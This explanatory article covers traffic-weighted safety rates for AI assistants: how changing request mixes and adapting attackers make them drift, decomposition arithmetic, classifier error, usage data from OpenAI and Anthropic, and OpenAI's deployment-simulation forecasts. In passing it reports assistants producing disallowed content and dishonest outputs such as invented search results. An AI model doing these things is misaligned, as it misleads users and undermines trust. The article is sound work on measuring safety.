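# How changing user requests and adapting attackers limit traffic-weighted AI safety metrics

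## What a traffic-weighted safety rate measures and how it goes out of date

A traffic-weighted safety rate is the share of an AI assistant's responses in real use that break its developer's safety rules. To estimate it, an evaluator sorts requests into categories, such as health questions or attempted attacks, measures how often the assistant fails in each, and averages the results, weighting each category by how common it is. Assistants fail much more often in some categories than in others. ChatGPT, for example, might give an unsafe answer to one in ten thousand recipe or spreadsheet questions, but to one in twenty-five requests from people deliberately trying to extract something forbidden.

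A traffic-weighted safety rate goes out of date even if the model doesn't change, because people start asking for different things and attackers change their methods when a defence stops them.

### The formula

Let *w* be a category's weight, meaning its share of all traffic in a stated period, and let *r* be its within-category rate, meaning how often the assistant fails on requests of that category. The traffic-weighted rate *R* is the sum over all categories of weight times rate:

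R = Σ w·r

Take an imaginary assistant with three categories of traffic.

| Category | Weight | Failures per 100,000 responses | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 97% | 10 | 9.7 |
| Sensitive personal requests | 2.5% | 400 | 10.0 |
| Attempted attacks | 0.5% | 4,000 | 20.0 |
| All traffic | 100% | | 39.7 |

Attempted attacks make up 0.5% of requests but account for half of all failures. A small absolute error in that 0.5% therefore distorts the estimate more than a large relative error in the failure rate for everyday requests.

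An evaluator gets the weights by counting requests in usage logs, and gets the rates by running test requests and grading the responses, which costs more. As a result, the weights and rates often date from different times. An evaluator can also skip the categories and grade a uniform sample of real traffic, which needs no separate weights because each kind of request appears roughly in proportion to its share of traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do this before a model's release with a method they call deployment simulation. They take recent real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next response, and count the failures. Their forecasts still depend on the period the conversations came from, and they describe the forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic.

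A developer can use a figure like this to decide whether to release a model and how much protection to put around it. At a hundred million responses a day, an R of 39.7 means about 39,700 failures a day, and the developer can judge whether that is tolerable. OpenAI faced a smaller version of this question in July 2026, when its simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of conversation turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company found the relative increase notable but the absolute rate low enough to meet its safety bar.

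### Why tests built from hard cases give a different number

Most safety tests cannot support that kind of judgement. Developers fill them with prompts they expect to go wrong, because a test that a model nearly always passes does little to help them improve the next model. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for example, are a set of difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

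Failure rates on hard cases are much higher than those in real use, and the size of the gap varies by type of content. Williams and colleagues list hard-case failure rates beside the rates they later measured in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of the hard cases and in 110.2 of every 100,000 real turns, a difference of about sixty times. For violent content, the figures were 16.9% and 13.7 per 100,000, a difference of more than a thousand times. Someone reading only the hard-case results would think violent content was the bigger problem, but sexual content was eight times as common in real use. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the hard-case failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

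No conversion factor will turn one kind of figure into the other. The real rates also have limits. An automatic grader labelled the responses, and the researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, so the rates describe only the remaining use.

Hard-case tests are also useful because R counts mild and catastrophic failures equally, and because very rare failures may never appear in a sample of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company's method can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages.

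### Mix drift and rate drift

Suppose the developer doesn't change the imaginary assistant for six months. During that time, more people ask it about illness, debt and divorce, so sensitive personal requests rise from 2.5% to 5% of traffic and the share of everyday requests falls by the same amount. R rises to 9.45 + 20 + 20 = 49.45, even though the model is no worse at any kind of request. This change in the weights over time is called mix drift.

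If the weights stay at their original values but attackers find a better method and their attempts succeed twice as often, the within-category rate for attacks rises from 4,000 to 8,000 and R rises to 59.7. This is rate drift, a change in the rate within a category that occurs because the requests in it have changed, even though the model has not. If the weights also change as before, R is 69.45, or 1.75 times the published figure.

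Any change in R splits along these lines. Write w₀ and r₀ for the old values, and Δw and Δr for the changes. The new rate is the sum of (w₀ + Δw)·(r₀ + Δr). Multiply that out, subtract the old sum, and what remains is

ΔR = Σ Δw·r₀ + Σ w₀·Δr + Σ Δw·Δr

The terms are, in order, mix drift, rate drift and their interaction. In the example they come to 9.75, 20 and 0. The interaction is zero because the category that grew was not the one whose rate rose.

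Attackers' success rate and their share of traffic may well rise together, since a method that works can draw more people to try it. Suppose attacks double their success rate and also double their share, to 1% of traffic, again replacing everyday requests. R rises from 39.7 to 99.65. Mix drift accounts for 19.95 of the increase, rate drift for 20, and their interaction for another 20, because the additional attacks also succeed more often. An evaluator who estimated the two drifts separately and added them would miss about a third of the rise.

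Demographers have long used this kind of arithmetic. In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a version for comparing death rates between populations with different mixes of age, sex and race. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out the formulas. Kitagawa had one version with a separate interaction term and another with only a mix part and a rate part. In the two-part version, the mix part multiplies each change in share by the average of the old and new rates, and the rate part multiplies each change in rate by the average of the old and new shares. This splits the interaction equally between the two parts, so the rise of 59.95 becomes 29.95 from the mix and 30 from the rates. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies the two-part version to changes in stillbirth rates over time, and interprets the mix part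 as the difference that would appear if only the group shares had changed.

Machine-learning researchers sometimes split the increase differently. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a formula that measures the change in rates at the new weights. This assigns the whole interaction to the rates, so 19.95 comes from the mix and 40 from the rates. All of these splits are arithmetically correct, but they can attribute either a third or half of the same increase to changing traffic, so anyone who publishes a split has to name the convention.

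Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and the rates, not individual records, so a developer could publish the split without disclosing any conversations.

Because the weights always add up to 100%, a shift in traffic changes R only if it is between categories with different failure rates. If half the people asking for recipes switch to asking about spreadsheets, and the assistant fails equally rarely on both, R stays the same even though the mix of requests has changed a great deal. A steady R is also weak evidence that traffic and failure rates have stayed the same. If attacks become twice as successful while their share of traffic halves, R rises only from 39.7 to 39.725.

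### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians have names for these changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs to a model changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. Here the outcome is whether the response breaks a rule. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the idea to Shimodaira in 2000. In concept shift, the probability of the outcome for a given input changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of raising the threshold above which a case counts as positive, which turns some old positives into negatives.

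Definitions of "concept shift" vary. *Shift Happens* (2021), which draws on the taxonomy in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), uses the term only when the overall distribution of inputs or of outcomes stays the same. The looser sense, without that restriction, suits safety rates better because the mix of requests and the rates can change together in real traffic.

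If X is the category of a request, the translation is direct. Mix drift is covariate shift and rate drift is concept shift.

Whether a change counts as rate drift or mix drift depends on how finely the evaluator divides the traffic. A fixed model under a fixed rule should fail on the same conversation about as often in September as in March, as long as any outside tools it uses behave the same way. The rate for "attempted attacks" changed because people sent different attacks. Suppose the category contains an old method that succeeds 2,000 times in 100,000 attempts and a new one that succeeds 10,000 times. If the new method's share of attacks grows from a quarter to three quarters, the category's rate rises from 4,000 to 8,000 per 100,000. This rise is rate drift if the evaluator puts both methods in one category, and mix drift if each method has its own.

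*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for splitting a fall in a model's performance into parts, using any label an analyst chooses to attach to the data. A large change within a label can mean that the label does not capture what matters, so a safety evaluator might consider dividing a category whose rate keeps changing.

R can also rise when the developer tightens its policy or replaces its automatic grader, because identical responses start to count as failures. Dividing requests into finer categories cannot explain this rise as a change in the mix of requests. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results on hard cases because the graders had changed since the company first published those results. The rise is not evidence about users or attackers, so an evaluator who wants to measure drift has to grade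 old and new responses with the same grader.

### What reweighting repairs

The cheap way to update R is to keep the old test results and put in new weights. This is reweighting:

reweighted R = Σ w₁·r₀

where w₁ is the new weight. It amounts to counting each old test result w₁/w₀ times. When sensitive requests go from 2.5% to 5% of traffic, every old result in that category counts double, and every everyday result counts about 0.97 times. The answer is 49.45, exactly right, and nobody has had to run or grade a new test.

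The reweighted figure is exactly right here because the rates did not change. If attacks had also become twice as successful, reweighting would still give 49.45, but the true figure would be 69.45. New weights cannot correct this, since w₁ contains no information about r₁. An evaluator can count requests to find out how many attacks arrived, but must grade responses to recent attacks to find out how many succeeded. *Shift Happens* notes more generally that concept shift is hard to adapt to because the relation between input and outcome has changed in an unknown way. A reweighted figure is also easy to mistake for a current one, because it may combine week-old log counts with year-old test results.

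Cai and colleagues similarly match remedies to causes. Reweighting the old data can work when the new data contain more of the hard cases already present in the old. When outcomes have changed for the same inputs, developers may need to collect and label new data or find better features. For example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs is 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model found difficult, reweighting the West Virginia records may be enough to fit a better model. If people of the same description are more or less likely to have jobs in Maryland, researchers would have to survey people there.

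Even valid reweighting magnifies noise. If the assistant fails on 8 of 200 attack prompts in the test set, chance alone makes that count uncertain by about 3 either way, so the attack contribution of 20 is uncertain by about 7. Doubling the weight of attacks raises the contribution to 40 and its uncertainty to about 14.

### Requests that no test item covers

Both drifts involve categories that the evaluator already tests. The sum omits any uncovered category, meaning a kind of request that occurs in real use but has no items in the test set. Suppose the developer connects the assistant to people's email, and requests to act on messages become 1% of traffic, with a failure rate of 2,000 per 100,000. If the other categories shrink in proportion, the true R is 0.99 × 39.7 + 0.01 × 2,000, or about 59.3. The evaluator still gets 39.7 because the calculation includes only the three tested categories.

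Reweighting cannot help with new kinds of input, because there are no old results for them to count more heavily. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. Cai and colleagues compare outcomes only over inputs common to both periods. They put poor performance on rare or unseen inputs into a separate term, and the remedy for it is to collect examples of the new kind.

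Until someone tests the new requests, R can only be given as a range. If a share *u* of traffic is uncovered, R is at least the covered part (if the assistant fails on none of the new requests) and at most the covered part plus *u* (if it fails on all of them). With 1% uncovered, the range is 39.3 to 1,039.3 per 100,000. The test results do not rule out the upper end, although nobody expects the assistant to fail every time.

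The evaluator can at least measure *u* from the logs if the sorting system has a category for requests it does not recognise. A system that must choose among the three existing categories will probably file the email requests under everyday use, and the measured uncovered share will then be zero.

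## Measuring how the mix of requests changes

What people ask the large assistants for has changed a great deal in two years. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.58 million messages that adults with consumer accounts sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that over that period writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. OpenAI now publishes regularly updated figures as OpenAI Signals. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that in this series writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21%, practical advice is the largest category at 28.1%, and coding help has fallen to 4.6%.

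A safety evaluator cannot put these shares directly into the formula for R. A request for how to make a poison and a request for a train time both count as seeking information, but an assistant will probably fail far more often on one than on the other. The evaluator can still use the methods, and the published figures give some idea of how fast the mix of requests can change and why.

### Assigning shares with a topic classifier

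Developers use a language model to sort conversations into categories because there are too many for people to read. The developer writes a list of categories with a description of each, draws a random sample of conversations, has the model assign each one to a category, and divides each category's count by the total. David Deming, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, writes in the newsletter forklightning that the team used GPT-5 to label messages by topic, by the user's intent and by whether they concerned work, among other things. Anthropic uses its assistant Claude in the same way for the Anthropic Economic Index, its recurring study of how people use Claude.

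Sampling error is rarely the problem. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* conversations is about √(p(1−p)/n). With a million conversations, the number Anthropic samples, an attack share of 0.5% has a standard error of only 0.007 percentage points.

The classifier's mistakes matter much more. Suppose it recognises 90% of attempted attacks and wrongly labels 1% of all other requests as attacks. The measured share is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5%, or about 1.45%, nearly three times the true figure. In general, if *s* is the fraction of a category's requests that the classifier catches and *f* is the fraction of other requests that it adds by mistake,

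measured share = f + (s − f)·p

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve this for p. The formula also shows that a classifier with steady errors measures absolute changes better than ratios. If attacks double from 0.5% to 1% of traffic, the measured share rises from 1.45% to 1.89%. The absolute increase of about 0.45 points is close to the true 0.5, but the relative increase is less than a third.

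Estimating s and f requires human labels, and privacy rules limit which conversations a human may read. In the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) describes checking its new classifiers against a human researcher on a small set of transcripts whose users had given permission by sending feedback. The company acknowledges that these transcripts do not fully represent its traffic and claims only "directional accuracy". That is enough to tell whether coursework went up or down, but not to estimate the weight on attacks, where an error of half a point in f is as large as the weight itself. The transcripts probably also include few attacks, because people trying to break an assistant are unlikely to send much feedback.

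### New product features

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, multimedia made up 7.8% of messages, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures. The report gives no share for the weeks before the launch, but says the share had been rising since the start of the year, so the launch cannot account for all the growth.

Between August and November 2025, Anthropic added file creation, persistent memory and Skills (a way of customising workflows) to its Claude.ai chat product. Over the same months, the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, fell from 39% to 32%. Anthropic suggests that the features may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. However, between the two measurements it also replaced the model that labels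 the conversations, Claude Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such replacements tend to have modest effects, but a seven-point fall is also fairly modest, so the change of labelling model may explain some of it.

New products can also move requests from one log to another. On Claude.ai, "computer and mathematical" tasks, which are mostly coding, fell from 40% of conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. In the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, they rose from 44% in August to 46% in November. In the index's March edition, Anthropic (2026) describes coding as moving from the chat product to the API, where its coding agent Claude Code accounts for a large share of the traffic. An evaluator of the chat product should therefore lower the weight on coding, but an evaluator of all the company's traffic should not, because those requests still reach the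 company through the API.

These comparisons are all between different periods, so they mix the feature's effect with the effects of anything else that changed. A developer could measure the feature's effect better by giving it to a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves ask for in the same week.

### New users

The share of ChatGPT messages sent by users aged 35 and over was 5 percentage points larger in mid-2026 than in the second quarter of 2025, and in France and the Czech Republic it rose by more than 10 points. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* calculates these changes from three-month averages, using only messages from users who had stated their age.

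The effect of such a change depends on how differently the groups behave. If a group's share of messages grows by *g*, and a fraction *a* of its messages falls in some category compared with *b* for the users it displaces, the category's weight changes by g·(a − b). This change is often small. In the data behind *How People Use ChatGPT*, 16% of messages from users aged 66 and over concerned work. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that 73% of all use in June 2025 was unrelated to work, which leaves 27% that was related. Even if users over 65 had supplied the entire 5-point increase and displaced average users, the share of work requests would have fallen by only 0.05 × 11, or about half a point. Ageing therefore explains very little of the fall from 51.6% to 32.2% in the Signals series, which Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall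 to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

Anthropic reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12% and work stayed at about 46%. It attributes the changes to students in some countries being on winter break and to more casual users signing up from around February.

Shares have to add up to 100%, so some of the rise in personal use comes from the fall in coursework. If students had sent fewer coursework requests and nobody else had changed, personal use would have reached 38% and work 50%. Personal use actually rose four points more than that, and work did not rise.

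New users probably account for part of those four points. In February, 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. But 38% is still above the November average of 35% for all users, so established users seem to have changed too. Keeping raw counts alongside the shares makes it much easier to tell whether personal requests grew or coursework requests shrank.

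### Seasons and news events

The fall in coursework is the best example in these data of separating a seasonal effect from other causes. According to PPC Land, coursework fell by 12 points in countries where students were on break and by 5 points where term was under way. If coursework would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries, the holidays account for about 7 points of the 12-point fall, and other causes account for the remaining 5.

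Seasonal changes can also distort what looks like a longer-term trend. Educational tasks rose from 9% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November 2025, but those months fall at different points in the academic year. Comparing the same week in successive years would remove most of the school calendar's effect, but it requires waiting a year.

For the index's June 2026 edition, Anthropic began sampling some conversations every day instead of a single week at a time, which made much shorter cycles visible. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use in chat and Cowork, its product for longer tasks, rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. At weekends people ask more for emotional support, medical information and investment advice, subjects where a safety evaluator might expect a higher failure rate. If traffic were equal every day, personal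 use would average about 39% over the week, so a sample drawn only from weekdays would put it four points too low. The mix also changes within a day, with recipe requests 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average and requests for sleep advice peaking at around 5 a.m.

Tax requests were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. In a seven-day sample containing those two days and five ordinary ones, tax requests would have (2 × 8 + 5 × 1)/7 = 3 times their usual share. An evaluator who based the weights on that week would give tax requests too much weight until the next update.

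Unlike a tax deadline, an election upset or a disease outbreak comes without notice, and the tax figures can't show how large the resulting surge in requests would be or how long it would last. A company that samples one week every three months would most likely miss the surge. Daily sampling would at least record it, and the same counts could be used to trigger an alarm for sudden changes.

### Languages and regions

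OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* tracks changes in the languages ChatGPT users write in, but it doesn't give evaluators the share of traffic to use as a weight for each language. It assigns each user the language they use in the most messages, so a person who writes 60% of their messages in Hindi and 40% in English counts only as a Hindi user. For each month, it takes the users active in the seven days before the month began and reports each language's share of them relative to its share in July 2023. A language that grew from 0.1% to 0.2% of users would therefore have the same curve as one that grew from 10% to 20%. The chart includes only languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, so it would omit a language that had largely fallen out of use on ChatGPT by then.

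Anthropic's regional figures have a similar drawback. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of Claude use from the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person rose from 45% to 48%. Within the United States, the share from the top five states fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. Anthropic adjusts both figures for population, which is useful for studying who has adopted Claude, but traffic weights should be based on unadjusted shares.

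If regional growth continued, it would change the mix of requests, because people in different places use assistants differently. In the January edition, coursework's share was highest in the countries with the lowest income per head, while the share of personal use was highest in rich countries. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which lets outside researchers track part of this change over time. The data cover only work use on consumer accounts.

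### Measuring the distance between two samples

A classifier that counts requests by category misses changes within a category, such as recipe requests becoming longer and more demanding, or a new kind of request being filed under an old heading. An evaluator can instead measure the difference between two samples of text directly, without using categories. One score for this is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. It works on any two samples, including prompts from March and prompts from September.

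1. A language model converts every prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar prompts get similar numbers.
2. An algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. The share of each sample in each cluster gives two histograms, P for the older prompts and Q for the newer ones.
3. For each value of λ between 0 and 1, the evaluator forms a blend R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q and calculates how far P and Q each lie from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R_λ) = Σ P·ln(P/R_λ), which is zero when the two histograms are the same.
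4. Each divergence becomes a number between 0 and 1 through exp(−c·KL), where c is a constant, usually 5. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point. As λ varies the points trace a curve, and the area under the curve is the score.

Suppose there are only two clusters, cooking and coding. The older sample is split 50–50 between them and the newer one 80–20, so the equal blend is 65–35. The older sample's divergence from the blend is 0.047 and the newer one's is 0.054, which gives a point at about (0.76, 0.79). If both samples were split 50–50, every divergence would be zero, every point would be at (1, 1), and the score would be 1. Samples with no cluster in common score close to 0.

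Even two samples from the same traffic will score a little below 1, because chance puts slightly different numbers of prompts in each cluster. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline, which comes from drawing random pairs of samples from a single pool of prompts, each the same size as the samples in the real comparison, and scoring each pair. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this with 72 random pairs and got an average MAUVE of 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Against that baseline, a score of 0.95 between March and September would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

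The baseline is even more important for some other measures. The same study used BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two samples share and gives higher values to more similar samples. Random pairs, which had no real shift between them, averaged only 0.57, a value that could be mistaken for a large shift without the baseline. The study also used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on one sample predicts the other. Perplexity was slightly lower between different groups of users than between random pairs (0.0075 against 0.0086), so it failed to show a difference that appeared in both MAUVE and BLEU.

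MAUVE can miss small changes in the mix of requests that matter for safety. Suppose attempted attacks form their own cluster and double from 0.5% to 1% of prompts, while the other clusters keep their relative proportions. With c = 5, the score stays above 0.99, and the variation between random samples would hide the change. In the imaginary assistant, the same doubling raises R by 50%. A low score is therefore a good reason to look at what has changed, but the categories that contribute most to R can still change substantially when the score is high.

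### How far prompts moved in WildChat

Seegmiller and Preum's study, LENS ("LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift"), measured how much real prompts differ across time, users and places, and how much worse a model performs when its training prompts differ from those it receives in use. The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection that gave people free access to OpenAI models in exchange for permission to use their data. Outside researchers use WildChat as a substitute for private traffic, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that public collections lean towards casual use. LENS used only the first message of each of about 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

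The researchers set up 192 comparisons: 64 between earlier and later prompts, 56 between groups of users, and 72 between regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo. They grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent. For each comparison, they measured the distance between the two sets of prompts. They also fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each training set contained prompts from one side of a comparison and the original OpenAI responses. Each fine-tuned model then answered prompts from the other side, as did a model whose training data included that side, and GPT-4o judged which had followed the user's instructions better.

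| Comparison | Mean MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.96 | | | |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Groups of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, combines all three kinds of comparison and is a poor measure of the effect of prompt age. Models trained on older prompts lost 44% of their comparisons and won 37%. Excluding ties, they lost about 54%, compared with the 50% expected if both models were equally good.

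That small gap probably understates how much training on old data hurts performance, because the comparison model's training set also contained old prompts. For example, to test a model trained on months 0 to 2 on prompts from month 5, the researchers compared it with a model trained on months 0 to 5, and about half of that model's training data came from months 0 to 2.

The distance of 0.54 is more useful than the win rates for estimating weights. It is the distance between prompts pooled from everything up to some date and prompts from a single later period, which is similar to the gap an evaluator faces when applying old weights to new traffic. The distance grew as the two periods moved further apart, but it can't be converted into a monthly rate. The study's "months" are twelve batches of equal size, so a batch covers fewer days when traffic is busy.

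An evaluator also can't infer the damage from the distance between two sets of prompts. Measured by MAUVE, user groups were closer to each other than earlier prompts were to later ones, but the loss rate was twice as high across user groups.

The regional score of 0.05 is low enough to be somewhat suspicious. One of the study's example prompts from Paris is in French, so the language filter let some French through. Both Pennsylvania examples ask for scripts about college sports, and both Massachusetts examples ask for "vividly detailed" stories. A few very active people in each place could produce that pattern. To measure a region rather than its heaviest users, an evaluator should cap the number of prompts from each person.

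To compare prompts over time, the researchers read 30 pairs, choosing typical prompts from the earlier sample and the prompts least like them from the later one. The later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit formatting instructions, while the earlier ones tended to be more casual. The researchers suggest that people's expectations had changed as well as their topics. A topic classifier would miss most of that change. It is unclear whether the change affects safety, because the study measured how well models follow instructions, not how often they break safety rules. The study also used a version of WildChat with the toxic conversations already removed, so it leaves out much of the traffic that most worries safety evaluators.

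### False drift

Changes to the measuring instrument can cause false drift, where a measured share changes even though people are asking for the same things as before. Suppose a developer improves its attack classifier so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary requests instead of 1%. If attacks stay at 0.5% of traffic, the measured share of attacks falls from 1.45% to 0.95%, and attacks appear to have dropped by a third.

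Joining two of OpenAI's data series can suggest a trend opposite to the one within a single series. *How People Use ChatGPT* put information-seeking at 24% of messages in mid-2025, and the Signals figures of October 2026 put it at about one in five, which would suggest a fall. But Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, describes the Signals series as showing an increase, though a smaller one than in the earlier data. Similarly, the share of work requests seems to rise from the study's 27% in June 2025 to 32.2% in Signals, but Signals itself shows a long fall. Some of the discrepancy could be real change after mid-2025. However, the two sources also give different figures for writing in mid-2024, 36% in one and 34% in the other, so at least part of the discrepancy must come from how OpenAI measured the shares.

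Anthropic's figures for coding are also inconsistent between editions. The March 2026 edition gives computer and mathematical tasks 35% of Claude.ai conversations and says their share had fallen by 18% since August 2025, which implies about 43% in August. But the September 2025 edition, which covered August, put coding at 36%, so the published shares alone show almost no change. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March edition, points to a possible reason: Anthropic had moved from the 2010 to the 2019 version of the occupation codes it uses to sort tasks.

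Measured distances between samples can also change when the requests haven't, because they depend on the embedding model. On the same WildChat prompts, the average MAUVE across time was 0.51 with one of Seegmiller and Preum's embedding models and 0.55 with another. An evaluator who changes the embedding model has to recalculate the old scores and the random baseline with the new model.

What counts as one request depends on the logging rules. Claude Code breaks a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's system labels each call as a separate task. If a programmer moves from the chat window to Claude Code, one conversation can become dozens of records without any more programming. Counting every record may well be right for a rate per response, but the evaluator has to use the same unit in both periods being compared. The products and length of time covered can also change. The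 March edition's 42% for personal use came from one week of Claude.ai, while the June edition's weekday and weekend figures cover chat and Cowork over a longer period. The difference between 42% and a weekly average of about 39% is therefore not evidence that personal use fell.

The set of people whose conversations a developer may examine can also change, for instance when the developer rewords a consent notice or changes a default setting. If half of the people attempting attacks opt out and nobody else does, the measured share of attacks falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, even though the assistant receives as many attacks as before. People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to opt out, so this error will tend to make traffic look safer than it is.

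A developer can measure most false drift by running the old and new methods on the same conversations. Suppose the old classifier labels 10% of June's sample as health questions and the new one labels 13%. If the new classifier then labels 14% of July's sample as health questions, about one point of the apparent rise from 10% to 14% is real growth, and the other three points come from the change of classifier. The same comparison works for changes to categories and logging rules if the developer still has the conversations. A developer that deletes logs after 30 days has to run the comparison before retiring the old method.

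This does not work when users opt out, because the developer is not allowed to read their conversations. The developer may still have message counts by country or product for all users, and can use them to check whether the users who opted out differ from those who didn't. But it can't tell from these counts whether the users who opted out were attacking the assistant.

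## Finding how far the safety figure moves

An evaluator who knows that requests have changed still doesn't know how wrong the old safety figure has become. To find out, the evaluator has to forecast failure rates from old conversations, wait for new conversations, and compare the forecast with the failure rates in the new ones. OpenAI did this in the deployment simulation study it published in June 2026.

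Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which they call "categories". Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Each category groups failures rather than requests, and has its own traffic-weighted rate.

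### How the researchers made and checked a forecast

The forecast for GPT-5.4 started from conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2, the model before it.

1. The researchers drew a uniform random sample of user messages, and GPT-5.4 wrote the response to each one in an environment built to resemble the live product.
2. An automated audit searched the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. The researchers added anything important to their list, then fixed the list and the grading instructions.
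3. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded each new response for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that failed was the forecast.
4. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, a window that ran from 7 to 21 days after release.

The method covers only one response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

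The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts on 6 March, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They could not have tuned the second set to the results, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would not have had that set.

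### Multiplicative error

The study mostly measures accuracy by multiplicative error, the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast/observed, observed/forecast)

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2× whether the real rate is 20 or 5. Ratios suit these data because some failures are far more common than others. An error of 5 per 100,000 hardly matters for fabricated facts, which GPT-5.4 produced 322 times in every 100,000 responses, but it is larger than the entire rate of 4.6 for extremist content.

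A ratio is not useful if one of the rates is zero, so the researchers calculated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N is the number of responses. Zero failures in 200,000 responses then gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across the 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. An error of a given size can be an overestimate or an underestimate, and the difference matters for safety. In the GPT-5.4 results, the nine largest errors were all underestimates.

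### Separating old conversations from a faulty simulation

A forecast can miss because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulation does not behave like the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

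- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering messages in GPT-5.2's conversations
- S, from GPT-5.4 answering messages in its own conversations, in the same simulation
- O, the rate observed in real use

F and S come from the same model in the same simulation, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. S and O both come from GPT-5.4's own traffic, so any difference between them comes from the simulation. The full error is the product of the two parts:

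F/O = (F/S) × (S/O)

Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 30, and the observed rate is 60. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and the simulation made it too low by a further factor of 2, so the full error is a factor of 3. The two errors can also cancel. If the forecast is 20, the second simulation gives 10, and the observed rate is 20, the forecast matches the observed rate even though the change in conversations made it too high by a factor of 2 and the simulation made it too low by the same factor.

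For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5×.

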